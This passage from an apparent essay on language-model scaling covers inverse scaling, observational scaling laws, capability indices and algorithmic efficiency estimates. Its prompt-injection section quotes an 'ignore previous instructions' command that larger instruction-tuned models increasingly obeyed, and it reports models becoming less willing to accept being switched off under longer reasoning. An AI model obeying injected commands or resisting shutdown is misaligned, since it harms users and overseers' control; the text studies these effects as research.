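NeQA makes it easy to see how this could work. To answer "A beagle is not a type of...?", a model needs to know that a beagle is a dog and to notice the word "not". Let q be the chance that it would answer the question correctly without the "not", and n the chance that it takes the "not" into account. With two options, and assuming that the two skills are independent, its score is

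$$S = qn + (1-q)(1-n)$$

In this invented example, neither skill ever gets worse, but the score falls by almost half before it recovers.

| Model | Knows the fact (q) | Notices "not" (n) | Score (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 65% | 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 80% | 10% | 26% |
| 4 | 90% | 60% | 58% |
| 5 | 95% | 95% | 91% |

Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, found that NeQA also combines two skills. Question answering improved steadily with scale, while understanding of negation followed an S-shaped curve with a sudden transition. With stronger prompts or model families, the overall trend changed from inverse to U-shaped and then to positive. The falling score is a sign that one skill has a higher threshold than the other.

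### Prompt injection, where progress reversed

A rising curve can also mislead a forecaster. In the Prompt Injection task, the model has to capitalise a series of sentences and ignore any instructions they contain. One sentence is a command to ignore previous instructions and list the Seven Dwarves, and the correct response is to capitalise that command.

Small models did badly because they couldn't follow the pattern at all. Loss fell as compute increased to about 10²¹ FLOPs, by which point models could reliably repeat or capitalise a sentence. Above that, loss rose in every model series in the contest as models started to obey the command. Extrapolating from models up to 10²¹ FLOPs would have predicted further improvement.

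Training models to follow instructions seems to have made this worse. The highest losses among large models came from model series that Anthropic and OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences or highly rated answers. Loss is the task's only metric, so part of the trend could come from models becoming more confident in the wrong response rather than choosing it more often.

Trends can even reverse more than once within one training run. When McKenzie and colleagues tested the largest Anthropic model in the contest at different points in its training, its score on Resisting Correction fell, rose, then fell again.

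### Later models on the prize tasks

OpenAI's GPT-4 did almost perfectly on Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra and well on Hindsight Neglect and Into the Unknown. But it scored below chance on Memo Trap, and worse than every GPT-3 model.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) appears to contain the most recent published results on the prize tasks. It tested three reasoning models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3) on nine of the eleven tasks. All three scored above 98 per cent on Modus Tollens. Most scores on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra were close to perfect, and newer models may do better still.

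These results show that most of the declines in performance were not permanent, but they don't establish compute thresholds. The developers have not published how much compute they used to train these models, and they changed the post-training as well as the scale.

Inverse scaling still appears in newer comparisons of model size. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 benchmark problems on which small open models averaged 66.1 per cent and large ones 41.5 per cent. Choosing problems on which large models do worse guarantees some gap, so the size of this one is hard to interpret. According to the title, limiting the length of answers reverses the ranking. If so, the large models could solve these problems but lost marks by writing too much.

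*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examines 375 cases in which a larger model that handles both images and text did worse than a smaller one. With step-by-step reasoning, the larger model recovered 43.5 per cent of the questions it had lost. The smaller model kept a clear lead in 96 cases, and the result reversed in 101.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

More inference compute can also make answers worse. Gema and colleagues tested nine reasoning models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team on tasks designed or chosen to expose this. In some tests they told the model how many tokens to spend on reasoning. In others they let the model decide, collected five answers to each question, and compared the shorter answers with the longer ones.

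The simplest task was to count fruits, such as an apple and an orange, in a prompt that also contained irrelevant probabilities or computer code. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was nearly perfect without reasoning, but with long reasoning its accuracy fell to 85 to 90 per cent on the prompts with probabilities and to about 80 per cent on those with code. When DeepSeek R1 set its own reasoning length on prompts with five distracting statements, its accuracy was 70 per cent on its shortest answers and 30 per cent on its longest. With a larger reasoning budget, OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable on the prompts with probabilities and improved on those with code.

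In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study hours were the best predictor, but several models gave more weight to sleep and stress as they reasoned longer. Adding solved examples to the prompt removed this effect for every model except o3-mini.

The third task used logic puzzles in which a set of clues determines who has which property. With no set reasoning budget, all nine models did worse on their longer answers. Comparing answers to the same question controls for its difficulty, but the extra reasoning may not have caused the errors, since a model may write more because it has already made a mistake. When the researchers set the budget, four of the models did better with more reasoning and most of the others showed no clear trend. The drops in Claude's counting scores are stronger evidence that extra reasoning caused the errors, because they also appeared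 with a set budget.

The team also asked models about risky behaviour. With longer reasoning, the share of answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60 to 47 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 72 to 76 per cent for o3. Most of the other trends were flat or noisy.

Longer reasoning did little harm on ordinary school arithmetic or on the prize tasks, so the errors that come with longer reasoning seem to differ from those that came with larger models.

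Follow-up work has found similar patterns on a wider range of problems. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises with reasoning length, peaks, and then falls. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) estimates that models start to overthink at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that merely wastes tokens from reasoning that turns a right answer into a wrong one.

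Training can change whether longer reasoning helps or hurts accuracy. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), longer reasoning made an untrained audio model much worse and gave no clear benefit after standard reinforcement learning. After training that also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, accuracy rose with reasoning length to a peak of 76.5 per cent.

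### More compute or a different objective

McKenzie and colleagues see inverse scaling as a result of training on a stand-in goal. Developers want correct answers, but pre-training rewards predicting text, and a model can get better at predicting text while getting worse at answering correctly. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, was more cautious, calling the idea that scale will never solve some tasks "still somewhat speculative".

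Asking whether a perfect predictor of text would get the task right can help distinguish the two explanations. On NeQA and Hindsight Neglect it presumably would, because people who write "not" usually intend the negation and sound advice about bets depends on the odds. The training objective therefore favours the right answer on these tasks, and the fall and recovery in scores suggest that learning to give it takes more compute than learning the shortcut.

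Memo Trap probably belongs with them. A text that asks for a quotation ending in "heavy" is likely to continue with "heavy", but such texts are much rarer than the ordinary quotation. The quantization model predicts that language models learn rare skills like this late. The same may be true of the programming test in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023), which swaps the names of two Python functions. Larger models were more likely to use the names in the usual way, which was wrong after the swap.

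If most people who write about a subject share a misconception, a model that predicts their text perfectly will repeat it, and more pre-training only improves the imitation. McKenzie and colleagues cite work that reversed this trend by changing the objective and training models on human preferences.

Reducing models' vulnerability to prompt injection also seems to require a change in training. Ordinary text has no reliable sign of which instructions to obey, and a model that gets better at following instructions may get better at following an attacker's. McKenzie and colleagues expected this weakness to keep growing with scale, but thought developers could reduce it by marking instructions and outside text differently during training.

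## Comparisons of models already released

Few organisations can afford to train a series of large models just to fit a curve. Testing models that other people have already trained costs far less. It also covers a wider range of compute and gives many more points for each curve. However, the researchers have no control over the training data, the architecture or anything else that affects a score. Researchers call a relation between compute and capability fitted in this way an observational scaling law.

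Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, compared 77 open models from 21 families, which are sets of related models of different sizes from one developer. The models' training compute, estimated with the 6ND formula, ranges from 1.3 × 10²⁰ to 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, a factor of nearly 50,000. The three Llama 2 models alone cover only a factor of ten.

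Comparing raw scores can be misleading when models differ in more than compute. BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, took 3.9 × 10²³ FLOPs to train and scored 31 per cent on MMLU. The much smaller phi-1.5, whose developers relied on synthetic text, took 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs and scored 44 per cent. A trend line through these two models would suggest that 330 times as much compute makes a model worse.

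### From benchmark scores to FLOPs

Ruan and colleagues get round this by adding a step between compute and the task. Their first equation treats each benchmark score as a weighted sum of a few underlying capability scores:

$$B_{i,m} \approx \gamma_i^{\top} S_m$$

B is the score of model m on benchmark i, S is the short list of that model's capability scores, and γ is the set of weights for that benchmark. The capability scores come from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores on which the models differ most, then the one that captures most of the remaining differences, and so on.

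"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" applied principal component analysis to models' scores on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and HumanEval. The first component explained nearly 80 per cent of the variation between models, and the first three together explained about 97 per cent. The first component is roughly an average of all eight benchmark scores, the second gives more weight to maths and code, and the third mostly reflects programming.

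The second equation relates these scores to training compute C:

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f$$

θ is a set of slopes and ν is a set of starting levels, and each family f has its own θ and ν. In families that kept a consistent recipe, the first component closely followed a straight line, and compute explained more than 90 per cent of its variation. The other two components followed their lines less closely.

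A third equation predicts the score Y on a new task:

$$\log\frac{Y_m}{1-Y_m} \approx \beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which is 0 at a score of 50 per cent and 2 at 88 per cent. The constants α and β are specific to the task and are the same for every model family. Two models with the same capability scores should therefore do equally well on the new task, even if one took a hundred times as much compute to train.

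The team expresses the result in FLOPs by calculating how much compute a Llama 2 model would have needed to do as well. The next table gives the slopes from the team's fitted formulas. The thresholds come from solving each formula for a score of 50 per cent, with compute in units of 10²¹ FLOPs, as in the team's list of models.

| Task | Gain in log-odds from ten times the compute | Llama 2 FLOPs to reach 50% |
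|---|---|---|
| 3-digit subtraction | 5.50 | 4.2 × 10²² |
| 2-digit multiplication | 2.22 | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| GSM8K, reasoning step by step | 2.04 | 5.1 × 10²³ |
| Unscrambling words | 2.00 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Answering questions in Persian | 2.32 | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |
| GSM8K, giving only the answer | 1.09 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| AgentBoard, tasks that take many steps | 0.98 | 4.7 × 10²⁷ |

On these figures, step-by-step reasoning lowers the compute threshold for school maths by a factor of 46. The table also seems to support the forecasters who expect agentic work to need far more compute, since AgentBoard has the shallowest slope and a threshold about 9,000 times that of school maths with reasoning.

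I would not put much weight on that factor. The largest Llama 2 model was trained with 8.4 × 10²³ FLOPs, so the AgentBoard threshold comes from extending a line through three models by nearly four orders of magnitude. In any such calculation, a shallow slope also raises the compute needed to reach the 50 per cent mark, so high thresholds and shallow slopes will tend to appear together even if nothing else connects them.

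The AgentBoard threshold also depends on the choice of Llama 2 as the reference family. The AgentBoard formula weights HumanEval, the programming test, most heavily, and the largest Llama 2 model scored 30 per cent on it. DeepSeek-Coder, a family trained for programming, reached 48 per cent with about a tenth of the compute. The threshold would probably be much lower if it were measured in DeepSeek-Coder FLOPs. Ruan and colleagues found something similar on GSM8K. Step-by-step reasoning began to help DeepSeek-Coder and Phi models at lower compute than other families, but then improved their scores less steeply.

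### Predicting stronger models

The method has done better at predicting one score from others. For most tasks, the team fitted its curves to 47 models trained with no more than 8.4 × 10²² FLOPs and tested them on 30 larger ones. On tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, the curves often predicted where scores would rise sharply, even when fitted to models that scored only slightly above chance. Predictions from training compute alone were much less accurate.

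The team then tested its curves on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks in which a model has to act over many rounds. It excluded the top tenth of models on each from the fitting: GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 on AgentBench, and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The curves predicted the excluded models' scores accurately, although every model used for fitting scored at least 10 points lower. When the team excluded the top fifth of models on AgentBench instead, the curve followed the trend but somewhat underestimated their scores.

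This is good evidence that ordinary benchmarks help predict agentic performance, but it is not evidence about compute. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the training compute of these models, and the prediction used GPT-4's scores on MMLU, HumanEval and other tests as inputs. Forecasting the performance of a model that has not yet been trained means predicting those scores first, which requires the second equation, with its separate line for each model family.

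Ruan's team also registered its formulas in advance, publishing them in May 2024 and comparing them in September with 20 newer models from eight families. These forecasts too were based on the new models' benchmark scores. The formulas predicted performance well on the emergent tasks, even for Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 450 times the compute of the largest model in the main fitting set. The forecast for GSM8K without step-by-step reasoning was "a bit off", in the team's words, but still more accurate than the forecast from compute.

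### What a common factor implies

If one component explains nearly 80 per cent of the differences between models, all tasks may respond to compute in much the same way, or the benchmarks may be too similar to reveal much difference between tasks.

The eight benchmarks are fairly alike. Six are multiple-choice tests, mostly covering common sense or general knowledge. When Ruan and colleagues later tried their method on harder benchmarks, they left out MMLU-Pro, a more difficult version of MMLU, because predicting it from the existing eight would have been trivial. Other researchers they cite found similar patterns elsewhere, including a single factor that explained 85 per cent of performance on two public leaderboards.

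The wide range of compute makes the common factor look even stronger. If a school tested children aged four to sixteen on reading, arithmetic and running, age would account for most of the differences on all three. Among children of the same age, the best readers might run no faster than the others. Similarly, among the models in Ruan's collection that used similar amounts of compute, the link between scores on different tasks can be weak.

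| Model | Training FLOPs | HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 66B | 7.1 × 10²² | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.4 × 10²² | 78% | 13% |
| StarCoder 15.5B | 9.3 × 10²² | 47% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 8.0 × 10²² | 53% | 48% |

The two families trained on code do far better at programming and far worse at common sense than the other families. Compute is roughly equal, so the difference in which task looks hard comes from the training data.

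Tasks can also share a common factor but have very different thresholds. From the smallest to the largest OPT model, compute grew about 500-fold and the HellaSwag score rose from 31 to 76 per cent, but the MMLU score rose only from 26 to 27 per cent, barely above guessing. Researchers can rank models on one scale, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, even if tasks become feasible at very different points on it.

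A component that explains little of the variation between benchmarks can still matter a lot for a particular task. In the fitted formula for 3-digit subtraction, a given change in the third component has more than six times the effect of the same change in the first. Across the tasks they tried, Ruan's team predicted most reliably with three components, and less reliably with the general score alone.

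### Separate slopes for separate skills

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, tried to estimate a slope for each underlying skill. They extended Ruan's data to 30 families and twelve benchmarks, and modelled the level of skill k in family i as

$$\theta_{ik} = \alpha_{ik} + \beta_{k1}\log N + \beta_{k2}\log D + \beta_{k3}\log N\,\log D$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The starting level α differs between families and accounts for differences in data quality and post-training. The slopes β depend only on the skill, so a family with better data starts higher but improves at the same rate as the others. In Ruan's equations, the slope can also vary between families.

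Because families share slopes, results from one model are enough to make predictions for a new family. Maia Polo and colleagues tested this by giving their method the scores of only the smallest model in a family and predicting the scores of the larger ones. Its errors were similar to or lower than those of a version that treated every benchmark separately, so assuming that benchmarks draw on a few shared skills seems to help.

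The analysis uses three skills. The first, called reasoning, affects scores on maths problems, science questions and logic puzzles. The second, knowledge, affects scores on ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande, which test common sense and basic facts. The third, instruction following, depends mainly on IFEval, which tests whether an answer obeys rules such as using a keyword a set number of times.

Reasoning depended mostly on model size and only slightly on the number of training tokens, while knowledge rose strongly with both. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, improved instruction following far more than extra parameters or tokens did. This suggests that pre-training compute is a poor measure of what a model needs to follow instructions.

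The fitted model's specific sizes and token ratios are harder to believe. For a budget of 3.3 × 10²² FLOPs, its optimum for reasoning is 31 billion parameters and about 6 tokens per parameter. For knowledge, the optimum is 370 million parameters and about 40,000 tokens per parameter. The constants from Apple's controlled runs implied 16 tokens per parameter for factual recall and 21 for school maths. The tests differ, but probably not by enough to explain such a gap.

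Both recommendations are also at the limits of the range the team allowed, with the fewest tokens for reasoning and the most for knowledge. One likely reason is that token counts vary little within a family. All three Llama 2 models were trained on 2 trillion tokens, and all eight Pythia models in Ruan's list were trained on 300 billion. Once each family has its own starting level, few comparisons remain for estimating the effect of more tokens.

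There is a deeper problem with reading off the slope of a skill. If Λ contains the weights that turn skills into benchmark scores, then for any invertible matrix M

$$\Lambda\theta = (\Lambda M)(M^{-1}\theta)$$

The skills on the right are mixtures of those on the left and have different slopes, but predict exactly the same benchmark scores. The team chose the version that was easiest to interpret, in which each benchmark depends on as few skills as possible. With two skills instead of three, instruction following merged with the others, and with four, the team's interpretation of instruction following no longer held. The slope of "reasoning" therefore depends partly on how the researchers chose to divide up the scores.

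### The same tasks in another language

Comparing task types is difficult when the training data suits some types better than others. *PoETa v2* (Almeida, Pires and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 models on 44 Portuguese tasks, 12 written in Portuguese and 32 translated from English. It labelled each task by format, such as multiple choice or classification, and by subject, such as maths or knowledge of Brazil. It adjusted every score for guessing, as the Apple team did, and put the results on a scale of 0 to 100.

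Llama 2 13B used about twice the compute of Llama 2 7B and averaged 41.5 across the benchmark, against 29.5 for the smaller model. Training on the right data produced a similar gain with very little extra compute. Sabiá 7B is the original Llama 7B trained on 10 billion more tokens, mostly in Portuguese. This added about 1 per cent to the compute and raised the average from 19.9 to 32.4.

The gains from such training also differ by subject. Curió 7B, made by training Llama 2 7B on another 100 billion Portuguese tokens, gained 10.9 points on tasks about Brazil and 8.2 on common sense, but lost 2.6 on maths and 2.8 on code. Including Curió in a plot of each subject's scores against compute would make progress look steeper on Brazil than on maths, only because of what the extra tokens contained.

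One part of the benchmark gives the same models the same tasks in different languages. Falcon 3 models with 1 billion parameters scored 31.0 on BIG-Bench tasks in English and 20.5 on the same tasks in Portuguese. Those with 10 billion parameters scored 62.8 and 60.4. The Portuguese tasks had a higher threshold but a steeper slope, so the Portuguese scores nearly caught up. In Held's experiments, by contrast, performance on Nigerian English, measured by loss, fell further behind as models grew.

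Almeida and colleagues chose tasks that a model can do with what it learned in pre-training. They left out code generation, complex reasoning and agentic tests, so the benchmark provides little evidence about the kinds of task that forecasters expect to need the most compute.

### The best scores for a given amount of compute

Averages mix careful training with careless training, but a developer with a fixed budget may care more about what a good training method can achieve with it. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates this from about 5,000 existing and 2,000 newly tested models released between 2022 and 2026. Most of the results come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which publicly ranked open-weight models (those anyone can download) until it closed in March 2025.

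The models had all been through post-training, often by people other than the original developers. For each one, the team looked up the pre-training compute of the base model and fitted an S-shaped curve to the upper edge of the scores:

$$q(z) = y_0 + L\,\sigma(a+bz)$$

z is the base-10 logarithm of compute, σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, y₀ is the lowest score and y₀ + L the highest. The team required b to be zero or more, so the curve can never show inverse scaling.

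The curve aims to lie above 98 per cent of the models at each level of compute. An ordinary fit would pass through the middle of the points, so the researchers used a lopsided measure of error called the pinball loss:

$$\rho(r) = \max(0.98\,r,\; -0.02\,r)$$

Here r is a model's score minus the curve's value. A model 10 points above the curve adds 49 times as much to the loss as a model 10 points below it. Minimising the loss therefore raises the curve until only about 2 per cent of models lie above it. The team used a slightly smoothed version of this loss.

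They avoided fitting the curve to the best scores because a single suspicious result could move it. One fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 48 per cent on hard maths problems, while the next best model built on the same base scored 8 per cent. The highest score also tends to rise just because more people have tried.

At 10²⁴ FLOPs, somewhat more than Meta used for Llama 3 8B, the curves give these scores:

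| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following checkable instructions | 83% |
| BBH | Logic and language puzzles | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge across many subjects | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard maths problems | 54% |
| MuSR | Reasoning over several steps about a story | 54% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% |

The scores are not a simple ranking of the tasks by difficulty, because guessing gives 25 per cent on GPQA but about 10 per cent on MMLU-Pro. Adjusting for guessing as the Apple team did lowers the GPQA score to 23 per cent and the MMLU-Pro score to 51 per cent.

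Zhang and colleagues found that three components explained about 95 per cent of the variation between models on these six benchmarks. Only the first clearly rose with pre-training compute, while the top scores on the other two barely changed as compute increased. In Ruan's data, however, the smaller components rose with compute within many model families. Differences between families' training recipes may hide those trends when researchers pool models from different families.

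### Boundaries that stayed still and one that moved

To test whether the curves hold over time, the team divided the leaderboard into four periods. The first ran to June 2024, and the other three covered the following nine months, to March 2025, in three-month blocks. The team fitted a curve to each period and counted how many models from the next period scored above that curve.

The share of models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 per cent on BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, so the best scores on these four benchmarks seem to have changed little from one period to the next for a given amount of pre-training compute. A curve that ignored compute did worse on average over the six tasks.

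That test is less strict than it sounds. The curve is meant to have 98 per cent of models below it, so the share can never be more than 2 points too high. If it is 2 points too low, twice as many models as intended are above the curve. The periods were also short, and people kept working on the same base models. In every period, for example, between 113 and 197 of the models were built on Llama 3 8B.

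By contrast, more models than expected beat the earlier curve on MATH Level 5, especially between the first period and the second. IFEval showed a similar but weaker shift. The team then tested 2,400 models missing from the leaderboard, some released as late as March 2026. The old curves still marked the upper limit on most tasks, but several newer models exceeded the maths curve, mainly at high compute. Models that had used less compute showed little sign of improvement.

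A separate analysis, based on model size and release date, shows roughly how large the change was. The table gives the fitted 98th-percentile score of a 13-billion-parameter model at the earliest and latest dates in the data.

| Benchmark | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% |

Models of this size did worse on maths than on MMLU-Pro at the start and much better at the end. A forecaster at the earlier date could reasonably have concluded that maths needed more scale, and so wrongly predicted that small models would master MMLU-Pro instead.

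Part of the rise reflects more compute, since developers now train models of a given size on far more text. The original Llama 13B was trained on 1 trillion tokens, which took 7.8 × 10²² FLOPs. Training a model of that size on the 15 trillion tokens Meta used for Llama 3 would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, close to the budget in the earlier table of attainable scores. At that scale, the two analyses roughly agree on MMLU-Pro, at 52 and 56 per cent, but give 94 and 54 per cent for maths. The comparison is rough because they use different data and methods, but the 40-point gap suggests that a curve pooled over several years badly understates the maths scores recent training recipes can achieve.

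### What the maths result can show

As in the Apple experiments, the threshold for maths seems to depend on the training recipe. On MMLU-Pro, base models scored close to the best post-trained models with the same compute, but on MATH Level 5 and IFEval they scored far lower. This suggests that post-training is the part of the recipe that matters most on those two benchmarks.

Zhang and colleagues count only the compute used to pre-train the base model, so two models built on the same base sit at the same point on the horizontal axis even if one had months of reinforcement learning and the other an afternoon of fine-tuning. They also leave out compute spent on producing training data. If a large model writes the worked solutions that a small model learns from, the large model's FLOPs aren't counted. Ruan's team gives this as the likely reason why the Phi models look so efficient.

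The fall in pre-training compute for maths could mean that maths now takes less compute in total, or that developers have moved the compute to another stage. Some of the gain could also come from training on the test task, which can raise scores without a matching gain in ability. The team looked for a related problem by checking whether models released after the AIME 2025 maths competition did better on it than their scores on an older maths test would predict. Across 90 models, it found a small rise that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). This result doesn't rule out a modest effect, and it comes from a different benchmark than the one that showed the fall in compute.

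Most of the curves describe open-weight models, and the leading commercial models may not follow the same curves. The team also fitted curves to a smaller set of frontier models, many of them closed, whose training compute is known or estimated. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA questions, rose clearly with pre-training compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock version of AIME did not. This fits the idea that something other than pre-training now explains why some models are better at maths than others, although the sample is small.

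Selection could also move the boundaries. People choose which base models to fine-tune, which skills to work on and which results to submit. If maths became a popular target in 2024, a larger share of the models at every level of compute would have had serious work on maths, and the 98th percentile would rise even if no one had discovered a better method. The top 2 per cent of the 156 models built on Llama 3 8B in late 2024 is about three models, so a few determined teams could shift the curve at that point. A task that attracted no such teams would appear to need more compute than it does.

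## Efficiency gains and the idea of effective compute

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, outperformed its predecessor, GPT-4.5, on many useful tasks, including coding and search. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 nevertheless probably took less compute to train. Until then, each whole-number generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Ranking GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 by training FLOPs alone would therefore put them in the wrong order.

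Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training. Until late 2024, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that costs $20 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train could match an older one that cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

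The comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute once experiments are included.

### From FLOPs to effective compute

Researchers account for better methods with a measure called compute-equivalent gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define it as a function f(C). If a model trained with the old method and compute C performs as well as one trained with the new method and compute

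$$\frac{C}{f(C)}$$

then the gain is f(C). For example, if the old method needs 10²⁵ FLOPs to reach some score and the new one needs 10²⁴, the gain is 10. The effective compute of the new model is its actual compute multiplied by the gain, or 10²⁵ FLOPs.

The definition requires knowing how well the old method would do with more compute than anyone gave it. To estimate this, researchers usually train a series of models with the old method and extrapolate from their results. They can also compare released models and try to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. This is difficult because methods improved over the same years that compute grew.

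### The early estimate from loss

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on Wikipedia articles or on Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They started from Hoffmann's formula for loss and let the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of data grow by a constant percentage each year. If effective parameters double every T_N months and effective data every T_D months, effective compute doubles every T_C months, where

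$$\frac{1}{T_C} = \frac{1}{T_N} + \frac{1}{T_D}$$

If each took 18 months to double, for instance, effective compute would double every nine months.

The best estimate is that better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given loss every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of nearly three each year. Growth in actual compute still contributed more to the overall improvement than better methods did.

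The estimate covers only pre-training. It assumes the same rate of progress on all the test texts, so it can't show whether models became efficient at some kinds of text sooner than others. It also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues found that versions in which the scaling exponents could change fitted the data almost as well.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes another weakness of the model, which assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, although some have better algorithms and data than others. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower.

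### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Loss on old collections of text is a poor guide to what recent models can do, but most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because early models all score near zero on a hard test and later ones all score near 100 per cent on an easy test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, with different units, as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

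The method gives each model a capability C_m and each benchmark a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. It then predicts every score from

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. To fix the units, the team set the difficulty of Winogrande, a test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, so its predicted score on Winogrande is σ(1.60), or 83 per cent.

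The fit uses neither training compute nor release dates. To bring compute in, the team assumes that

$$C_m = k\,\log F_m + b$$

F is training compute, log is the natural logarithm, k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the training method. Estimates of k from three model families, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, averaged 0.168.

With this equation, it is possible to convert the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 into compute. GPT-4.5 has a capability of 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65. The difference is 0.56, so matching GPT-5 with GPT-4.5's methods would take

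$$e^{0.56/0.168} \approx 28$$

times GPT-4.5's compute. If GPT-5 actually used half as much compute as GPT-4.5, its methods would have a compute-equivalent gain of 56. Part of that gain comes from letting the model reason for longer when it answers.

The conversion is very sensitive to k. With the same benchmark scores, the Llama 2 family's k of 0.20 turns the 28 into 16, while the Llama 3.1 family's k of 0.12 turns it into about 106.

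### Later estimates and their spread

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also estimates that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, excluding those known to have been trained on a larger model's outputs. Dividing this rate by 0.168 and exponentiating implies that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Across the three families, and including statistical error, estimates of this yearly reduction factor range from 1 to 50.

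*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), measures how quickly other developers can reproduce an existing capability with less compute. Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier, because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one and already knows that the goal is achievable.

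For each level on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, the full version of the MIRI post finds the models that reached the level with less training compute than any model before them. It then fits a line through their compute and release dates. The median fall in compute was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's confidence in each level was about 60-fold.

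| Estimate | Measure of performance | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 | Loss on text | About 3× | 1.8× to 5× |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | Capability from 38 benchmarks | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Ho and colleagues, comparing individual models | Capability from 38 benchmarks | About 10× | 2× to 400× |
| MIRI, 2023 to 2025 | Average of ten benchmarks | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× for its overall forecast of 20× |
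| Epoch AI, overall guess | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

In the MIRI analysis, the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls by between twofold and 30,000-fold a year, depending on the level. The steepest decline starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less compute. The drop occurred because xAI had used more compute than it needed to, not because training methods improved tenfold in a week. Removing Grok 3 still leaves a fall of about 3,000-fold a year at that level, so one unusual model doesn't explain the whole result.

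Two models from Alibaba's Qwen team give a more believable example. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and, in its reasoning mode, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. A critic commenting below the post pointed out that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to benchmarks, may have seen more of the questions in training, and often use more compute to answer. The first two would make methods look more efficient than they are, and the third moves some of the compute from training to use.

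*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that estimates can be misleading even when they agree. It compares three estimates that imply halving times of six to eight months and notes that two concern training compute, while the third concerns the cost of running a trained model.

Forecasts depend a good deal on the assumed rate of efficiency gains. Suppose training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues report for notable models, and a missing capability needs 10,000 times today's effective compute, as in Davidson's central guess for full automation. Reaching that level would take about 6.5 years without better methods, 3.7 years if efficiency also rose threefold a year, and 2.1 years if it rose twentyfold. This assumes the missing capability benefits from better methods as much as the average benchmark does, at every scale of training.

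### Gains that depend on scale

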